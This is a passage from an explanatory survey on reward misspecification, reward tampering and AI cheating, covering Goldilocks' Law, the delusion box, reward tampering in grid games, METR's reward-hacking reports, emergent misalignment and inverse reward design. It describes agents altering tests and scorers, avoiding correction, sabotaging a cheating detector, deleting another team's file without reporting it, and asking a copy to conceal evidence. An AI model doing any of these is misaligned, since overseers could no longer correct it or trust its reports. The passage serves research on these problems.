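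Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. For the grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. This estimate seems too high. The formula depends on how many bits it takes to identify *some* safe outcome, and if one record in 1,000 is safe, that takes about 10 bits however long the records are. It would take terabytes only if safe records were almost unimaginably rare. They may well be that rare among all possible strings of data, since most strings are noise. But designers could exclude noise with a short rule, whereas the theorem's third condition means no rule can cover more than one outcome.

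### Rules that cover many outcomes

Real evaluation functions consist of rules, and a rule such as "no hospital loses power" covers an enormous number of possible records. The second theorem allows for something similar. In it, outcomes fall into known groups that are independent of one another, and every outcome in a group is equally good. The formula stays the same, but p is now the chance that the agent can reach a group rather than a single outcome.

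This could greatly reduce the information the designers need. If each record independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a group of ten million records has over a 99.99% chance of containing at least one attainable record. The designers would then need to identify about one safe group instead of a million safe records.

Marklund and colleagues expect no such saving on the grid. They consider a case where similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a group is as hard to reach as any one of its members. That assumption seems doubtful here. Two records may differ only in the weather or the wording of a request, and the agent may be able to produce one but not the other for reasons that don't matter to the designers.

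The theorems show that a fixed score needs a lot of information when good outcomes have no pattern that designers can use, but not that human wishes lack such a pattern. On the other hand, "the power stayed on and nobody cheated on the tests" is only useful to an agent if someone can define cheating, and Hibbard's happiness detector had a similar problem with smiles.

The condition about the environment is also strict. Engineers writing a reward for a grid usually know a lot about it. In the simple case, designers who knew exactly which outcomes were attainable would only need to name a safe one. But to know that, they would have to know what an agent far more capable than themselves could do.

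Finally, the model assumes an agent that maximises its proxy exactly. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the agent, and the key collector did not even learn to pursue its reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that frozen agents don't explicitly optimise an objective once deployed, and leave open the question of when these agents are safe. They also expect designers could do better by updating the objective as the agent works.

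### Why a weaker agent can do better

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*, covers agents with limited capability. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards those with higher proxy scores, and pays a penalty for moving away from the original mixture. The new share of each policy is proportional to

starting share × e^(λ × proxy score)

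where λ is the optimisation pressure. The theorem holds if some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. Then, however little information designers can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the average true reward is above V₀.

For example, suppose that about half the time, an agent improves the maintenance schedule, which has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.9. Almost all the rest of the time, it changes nothing, which has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.8. Once in 1,000 times, it loosens the safety thresholds, which has a proxy score of 3 and a true value of 0.

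| Optimisation pressure λ | Improves maintenance | Loosens thresholds | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.1% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 80% | 8.8% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2% | 97.8% | 0.02 |

Light pressure mostly changes how often each of the two common behaviours occurs, and the proxy ranks those correctly, but strong pressure favours the rare behaviour that the proxy scores very inaccurately.

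The theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is or how to find the right λ. Its proof uses a proxy made from a weak signal of the true reward plus random noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a proxy that counts outages. Designers would still need measurements like those from the gridworlds and reward models. They would also lose much of the benefit of scoring outcomes, because an agent that stays close to its untrained behaviour is unlikely to achieve something as hard as curing cancer.

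### Leaving out one thing that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes a more specific kind of error in the proxy, in which the designers score only some of the things they care about.

The world has L *attributes*, and people want more of each. All of them draw on limited resources, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The proxy covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the designers left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

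Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers score only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

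| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The last 0.14 points of proxy cost almost 2 points of true value.

Here the final state is only a little worse than the first, because the minimum is zero. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. For any level of true value, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any chosen level.

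Diminishing returns can produce this condition. If the system could instead always trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and people valued the two equally, the trade would never make them worse off.

This model explains the loosened thresholds well. Safety margins compete with uninterrupted service, and the company scored only the service. The model also assumes much less about the proxy than the 2026 model does, because a score can measure everything it includes correctly and still lead to great harm.

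Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every unscored attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult if nobody has a full list of those attributes. It can also prevent useful changes. For example, the recommender in the table starts at the limit of its resources, so it couldn't improve without giving up some diversity or well-being.

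In the second remedy, the designers regularly revise the proxy so that it covers the attributes with the most value to gain per unit of resources. This works only if the robot changes things slowly and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot might destroy most of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first revision, so if the robot might be wasteful, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, provided the assumptions behind both hold. At each revision, the designers score the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resources, and the robot holds the rest constant.

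### What a score for situations cannot express

Even designers who know exactly what they want may be unable to express it with the usual kind of reward. This is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, action and next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

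The clearest example has two states and two actions, and can be turned into a small power-grid problem. An agent sets up two substations in turn, North and South, each as either the main or the backup supply for a hospital. The designers want one main supply and one backup, and don't mind which is which. The agent can tell from the state which substation it is at, but not how it set up the other one.

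Let the rewards at North be *a* for main and *b* for backup, and the rewards at South *c* for main and *d* for backup. With a discount factor γ, one round of visits earns:

| North | South | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Backup | a + γd | Yes |
| Backup | Main | b + γc | Yes |
| Main | Main | a + γc | No |
| Backup | Backup | b + γd | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designers choose. Later rounds multiply all four returns by the same factor, so they don't change this.

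The problem disappears if the state also records how the agent set up the other substation. The designers can then give a point whenever the two setups differ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains more generally when a Markov reward exists. If preferences between histories meet four standard conditions for rational choice, a reward can always represent them, but it may depend on the entire history.

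A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Putting the same first step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but must not reverse it. The hospital task breaks this condition because the designers prefer South as the backup after North is set up as the main supply, but prefer South as the main supply after North is set up as the backup.

So the limitation comes from what the state leaves out. Rewarding whole histories avoids this, but the agent or its designers may then need to remember everything that has happened, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

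Abel and colleagues provide an efficient method that uses a full model of the environment to find a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Designers who don't know which grid their agent will manage may therefore be unable to write a single correct reward, even if they could write one for each grid.

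Other ways of stating a task have different limits. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards made up of several separate numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For instance, designers could score main supplies and backups separately and require a minimum on each. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Each can express some rankings of policies that the other can't.

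The score in the 2026 model takes a whole record as input, so it could express the hospital task. But this also greatly increases the number of possible scores, and the designers still have to convey which one they mean.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Suppose the grid agent locks the company's engineers out, rebuilds the software over six months and then restores their access. If the company scores only the state of the grid at the end of the year, this plan can get full marks.

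In *Reward function design*, Byrnes distinguishes "the humans will remain in control" from "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI could achieve the second by disempowering people now and restoring their power much later. He argues that the first can't be reduced to a ranking of states long after the plan is complete, because it also depends on what happens along the way.

He sketches an AI that wants paperclips and judges each plan by how well it fits two ideas: that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and that humans will remain in control. The AI combines the two judgements to choose a plan. A grid agent built like this could reject the six-month lockout even if it expected an excellent grid at the end.

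The two judgements can still conflict. If they are combined in a weighted average, a large enough gain in paperclips could make up for some loss of human control. Byrnes expects powerful AI to have preferences about the distant future in any case, and he criticises people who think they can build one without them. The second judgement also depends on the AI's concept of control, which could be as faulty as a smile detector.

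Allowing preferences about histories also makes it harder to say that an agent is behaving badly by its own standards. Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to exchange one pizza for another and keeps returning to the one he started with. If the customer cares about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting money. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is paying for entertainment. Rohin Shah, whom Byrnes cites, pointed out that any behaviour is optimal under some preference about histories. So designers who give an agent preferences about histories still have to specify the right ones.

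Marklund and colleagues also define consequentialism more broadly than Byrnes, who limits it to preferences about the state of the world after a plan is finished. They let an outcome include everything observed along the way. If those observations show who is in control, a reward for keeping humans in control throughout still counts as consequentialist under their definition, and their theorems can still apply to it.

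### Scoring the agent's actions

Those theorems would not apply to an objective that scored actions directly. The simplest way to score actions is to train an agent to copy what people do. A grid agent that copied careful engineers would probably leave the simulator alone, but its training would not reward finding a better way to run the grid than theirs.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Gillian Hadfield, suggests a compromise. Employment contracts are incomplete too. An engineer paid a bonus for preventing outages could also loosen the safety thresholds, and the contract might not mention them. Most engineers wouldn't do it, partly because their colleagues and the law would treat it as wrong. The paper argues that AI needs to do the same, by giving negative weight to actions that human communities regard as wrongful when it assesses its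 rewards.

Penalising wrongful actions keeps the outcome score but makes some ways of raising it unattractive. Someone has to recognise those actions, which is easier when an agent edits a simulator than when it makes a gradual change. Raising a safety threshold by 1% may look like routine tuning, but an agent that does so fifty times raises it by 64%.

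## Agents that act on the scorer: the delusion box and recent coding models

The grid agent raised its score partly by changing the simulator that tested its code, which is a form of reward tampering.

*Wireheading* is an older word for the extreme case. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and gave them a lever that stimulated the area responsible for reward. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes how the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost interest in food, water and sex.

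Yampolskiy also describes two early cases in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could change its own rules for judging what was worth doing. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. In the other case, a rule appeared that looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them, which soon gave it a very high rating too.

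Lenat's solution was to move the scoring code out of Eurisko's reach. Yampolskiy expects this to work for weak systems but thinks a superintelligent one would probably break the protection or persuade someone to remove it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their *delusion box* is any device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. For the tidying robot, the box could be a photograph of a bare floor that the robot can tape over its camera.

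They considered four idealised agents modelled on AIXI, which differ only in what they try to maximise:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 every time.
- The *goal-seeking agent* scores a point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point is worth more the sooner it comes. It programs the box to show those observations.
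- The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce something monotonous.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. The box is little use to it, because the agent wrote the box's program and learns almost nothing from the output.

To see when the reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box, let P be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box earns at least P on average. Ignoring it earns at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world that had no box. The box is therefore the better choice once

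P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, or about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

The goal-seeking agent may try the delusion box at a much lower probability that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the real goal is ten steps away and the box can fake it in three, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough.

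Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with full proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

An agent that uses the box could still do harm. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still observe everything else and make plans. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because a rewritten agent might stop using the box. A robot with a photograph over its camera would have a similar reason to care what the people in the flat do, since they might take the photograph down. *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, mentions an earlier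 argument by Yudkowsky that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best choice for a real generally intelligent machine. But designers usually want something else, such as a tidy flat, and an agent whose only goal is knowledge has no reason to provide it.

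### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard, who had proposed the happiness detector, looked for a repair that would work for other goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), he describes judging that his dogs were reasonably happy, although he could neither see nor hear them, because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. Since he cared about the dogs, he also had a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

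An agent built on this principle works in two steps. It first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, and then it scores the state of the modelled world. Suppose a bare floor scores 1 and a floor half covered by a train set scores 0.5. If p is the probability that the floor is bare, given the robot's history, the score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5

When the robot tapes up its photograph, the camera shows a bare floor. But the robot saw the trains a moment ago and knows what it has just done, so p stays near 0 and the score stays near 0.5. The photograph also makes tidying harder. The history has to include the robot's own actions, because the camera would show the same picture if somebody had packed the trains away.

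Hibbard supports the method with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He also notes that designers have to write the scoring function before the agent has learned its model. They can only include specifications, such as a description and some photographs of a person, and hope that these later match something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, and if the wrong thing matches, it pursues something the designers didn't intend, as in the molecular smiley face example.

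The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard lets the agent follow a separate training function until its model is good enough, and the agent may need to keep learning after that. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates the danger of an inaccurate model with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a further problem for agents that learn what to value. Such an agent can shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy, even if it has no reason to deceive itself about the world. For example, a robot that learns what "tidy" means by asking people could ask only those with the lowest standards.

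### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, for example by editing the program that computes the score, or corrupt the information that the function receives, as the robot does with its photograph.

They illustrate the first kind with a grid game. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so they mean to give 1 point for each diamond and take away 1 for each rock. By mistake, the agent starts with a reward function that values rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past a person on the grid, the person corrects the function. The agent can also change it by stepping on special tiles.

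A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive. It avoids the person, makes both rocks and diamonds worth 1 point, and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it earns 3 points per time step, while the designers value this result at −1.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 that works like Dewey's box. The agent scores the predicted results of each plan with its current reward function. A standard agent scores the state Sₜ at a future time t as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ stands for the reward function in force at that time. With Schmidhuber's remedy, an agent deciding at time k uses R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so changing the function later can't directly raise the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the solution elegant and adds that it is easiest to build when the agent knows its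 reward function and doesn't have to infer it from the rewards it receives.

But designers sometimes need to change the function themselves, and agents of this kind can respond very differently:

| Type of agent | Behaviour in the grid game |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth a point and collects both |
| Uses its current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the person and the special tiles, and collects rocks |
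| Uses its current function and ignores future changes | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the person, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| Tries to learn the function the designers intended | Goes to the person as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that plans for changes to its evaluation function tries to prevent a correction, because it predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which scores badly by its current function. The agent that ignores future changes plans as if its function will stay the same, so it has no reason to prevent or seek a correction, or to protect a good function from accidental damage.

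An agent that tries to learn the intended function treats a correction as evidence of what people want. Its designers have to specify how people's corrections relate to their wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the agent might look for information in unacceptable ways, for instance by forcefully interrogating its user.

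Their results depend on three main assumptions about the reward function. It must affect the world only through the agent's actions, reveal nothing about what will happen next, and score only the state of the world, regardless of what the reward function will later be. The first assumption could fail if an agent changed its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate.

An agent that judges plans by its current function can still corrupt that function's input. If the tidying robot's function scores camera pictures, the robot can predict that taping up the photograph will produce pictures of bare floors, and its current function will give that plan full marks. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's design would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box.

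A function that scores the agent's whole history could in principle solve this by rewarding only the correct sequence of actions, but designers who knew that sequence could program it directly. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider Hibbard's approach, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly, and doing so is a general difficulty with rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts.

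Designers can combine these methods so that, under the assumptions, the agent has no reason to tamper with either the function or its input. But Everitt and colleagues stress that this does not solve the problem of choosing a good function. Even with a perfect defence against tampering, the tidying robot would still pack away the child's train set, because that really does make the floor bare.

### Three kinds of cheating

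Developers do not generally build language models to any of these designs, but they often reward the models for writing code that passes tests. Reports that a model has cheated on such tests can refer to three different things.

In *The Cheating Machine*, Bordoloi (2025) imagines a teacher who grades essays by word count and a student who types "blah" over and over. This student *exploits a weak test*, because the teacher counts the words correctly but the count is a poor measure of the essay. Yampolskiy mentions students who break into school computers to change their grades. They *alter the test*, or at least its result. A student who *wants the score itself* might cheat in either way, or might study hard because that is the surest way to get a good grade. Typing "blah" also doesn't show that a student wants the score, since the student may only want to go home early.

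A coding model exploits a weak test if it writes a program that works only for the examples in the test, and alters the test if it rewrites those examples or the code that reports the result. Neither action is enough to show that the model values the score for its own sake. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between exploiting an evaluator's blind spots and changing the tests, logs or tools that people use to check the work. They expect models to move from the first to the second as optimisation pressure grows.

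METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported both behaviours in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Some models changed tests or scoring code. Others found answers that the evaluators had meant only for checking, or used other loopholes. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates might differ partly because models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

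After o3 cheated, METR asked it ten times whether it had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The model could evidently recognise what the user wanted, but this ability did not prevent the cheating. Its answers don't prove that it was considering the user's intentions while it worked.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

By 2026, cheating could make a model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time. Length is measured by the time a human would need, not the time the model spends working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

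In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends enormously on what METR does with these runs:

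| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the model cheats on a task that would take a person thirty hours, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Leaving the run out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

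The lowest estimate is probably the most relevant for an employer, who gets nothing useful from a program that only appears to work. It is less useful for judging what the model could do if it stopped cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

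METR also believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the instructions and the wording of the task. Because the report drew on confidential information, OpenAI had to approve it before publication. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on coding tests might have learned nothing worse than how to cheat on coding tests. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Their experiment had three stages:

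1. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through additional training documents or in its instructions.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing ones that they knew a model could cheat on.
3. They tested it for other kinds of bad behaviour that this training had not rewarded.

The model's behaviour in the other tests became worse at about the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide harmful aims behind a friendly answer. Safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

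Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training helped. Another remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. According to the researchers, the model had learned from its earlier training to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and permission weakened the association. Similarly, people can lie in a party game without becoming less honest elsewhere.

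The researchers supplied the information about cheating and selected vulnerable tasks, so their figures don't show how often this happens in normal training. Their remedies may also be less effective than they appear. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it, and a test without the trigger would then miss it. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, another Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

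### Do the models want the score?

Researchers have direct evidence that models exploit weak tests and alter tests, because they can read what the models did. There is much weaker evidence that the models' goal is the score itself.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, though InternetUA describes them as looking for the answers. Agents that value a high score would want to understand the scorer, but so might agents that want to complete the task and see the scorer as the best guide to what it requires. Training could also have strengthened a habit of investigating scorers without making reward the agents' goal, much as training made the key collector pursue keys.

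The Anthropic experiment gives some reason to doubt that the model learned only to want a high score. The attempted sabotage is ambiguous, since a model that wanted high scores could gain from a weaker cheating detector. But permission to cheat changed the model's other behaviour, even though the model cheated almost every time with or without it. If the model had learned only to want a high score, permission should have made little difference. What it learned apparently depended on what the cheating meant in context, as well as on the reward. It could still have wanted the score among other things.

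Some cheating may be imitation. Sumer Vaid, a Harvard researcher, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports that 94% of coding agents that saw an accepted cheating solution copied one. The behaviour persisted on new problems and after rejection. This would be odd if the agents aimed only to have their work accepted, unless they expected the next attempt to succeed.

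A cleaner test would resemble the delusion box. Researchers could let an agent finish a task properly, then offer it a way to raise its recorded score without changing the work. An agent that wanted the score would have a reason to accept, while one that wanted working code would not. But a refusal would be hard to interpret if the agent suspected it was being tested.

### Lower rates in late 2026

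The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results on cheating for 20 models. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

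These percentages count not only tampering with a scorer but also cases in which an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Because the overall percentage includes cases like this, in which the agent did nothing to the test, it doesn't show how often a model alters its tests.

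Low percentages may be good news, but they could also mean that models have learned to avoid detection. METR had raised this concern in June, when it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. It found Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because people had been able to detect it. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

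Better training would also produce lower figures, and the Gray Swan results don't show which explanation is right. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise a test. METR thinks outsiders can't settle the question with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

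## Alternatives to a fixed function: the lava test and later proposals

In the grid game with rocks and diamonds, the agent that tried to learn its designers' real wishes went straight to the person who could correct it. Often no such person is nearby. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out what a robot can still infer from the reward function alone, by treating the function as evidence about the true objective. How much the robot can infer depends on the situations the designers had in mind when they wrote the function.

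In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so her function rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then Rob comes across lava. If Rob takes the function literally, it drives through the lava whenever that is the shortest way. But if Rob knows that Alice tested it only on grass and dirt, it can work out that she would have written the same function whether or not she minded lava, because none of her tests included any.

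### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method reverses the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, who started from a true objective and looked for the best reward to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a written reward and look for the true objectives that could have led to it.

Each trip has *features*, φ, such as the number of grass squares Rob crosses. A list of weights, w, gives the points for each feature, and the total reward is w·φ. Alice's true weights are w*, but she writes w̃, after thinking about a training environment M̃. Let φ̃ be the features that Rob would collect on average in M̃ if it pursued w̃. The main assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment:

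P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Suppose she can write only two rewards, and they lead to trips that are worth 10 and 8 to her. If β is 1, she writes the better one about 88% of the time. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write either one.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true objective:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

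P(w) is the prior, the probability Rob gave to w before reading Alice's reward function. Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward function Alice could have written, where φ is the behaviour each would have produced. Dividing by Z̃(w) stops Rob from favouring weights that would make every behaviour look good. If w gives a million points for every possible trip, Alice's choice of one particular reward function is no evidence for w.

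The training maps contain no lava, so Rob never crosses lava in training under any reward. Changing the weight on lava therefore changes neither exp(β w·φ̃) nor Z̃(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, Rob is exactly as unsure about the weight on lava after reading Alice's function as it was before, even if her function gives lava a weight of 0.

Calculating Z̃(w) exactly is impractical because Rob would have to plan a route for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. Rob can use a random sample of those rewards, or pretend that Alice demonstrated the behaviour β times and apply *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers a reward from examples of behaviour.

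### Planning a cautious route

Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each square of dirt costs 1. The short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, and the long route crosses eight squares of dirt. Rob considers three weights for lava equally likely:

| Points per lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 38 | 12 |
| 0 (as Alice wrote) | 18 | 12 |
| −10 | −2 | 12 |
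| Average | 18 | 12 |
| Worst case | −2 | 12 |

If Rob chooses the plan with the highest average reward across the possible reward functions, it drives through the lava. It would choose the same plan using only the mean of those functions, so its uncertainty about the reward goes unused. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have Rob choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward, which is the long route.

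The worst case depends on what counts as zero, though. Suppose Rob measures each route by how much better it is than the short one. The short route then scores 0 whatever the weight on lava, while the long route scores −26, −6 or 14. The long route's worst case is now −26, which is lower than 0, so Rob drives into the lava. Designers therefore have to choose a reference point. In preliminary tests, the best choice was the average behaviour from training, which gives Rob a reason to stick to the kind of trip that Alice expected. Taking the worst case separately for each step, instead of once for the whole trip, also helped.

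### The lava test

The experiments took place in a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often cautious robots touched lava, compared with a robot that took the reward literally.

In the two easier versions, Rob's sensors gave yes-or-no readings. One version had a lava reading, but its weight in the reward was arbitrary. In the other, Rob had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, much as points and winning diverged in the boat race. The cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors detected.

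The two harder versions had no lava reading. Each square produced 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she used 1,000 examples to fit a simple formula that predicted the points from the 50 numbers. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned points based on the label.

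The cautious robots did substantially better than the literal one, and they avoided lava reliably when the sensors gave simple readings. They did about as well with the fitted formula, but every method did much worse with the classifier. A classifier with three labels has to give lava one of them, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target. The labeling also removed much of the evidence that the terrain was strange before Rob made its inference.

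Caution can also make a robot miss something valuable. The two unknown squares in the example could have been gold, worth 10 points each, and Rob would still have gone the long way round. A robot that avoids everything new is safe but not much use in a changing world, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected it would eventually have to ask its designer questions.

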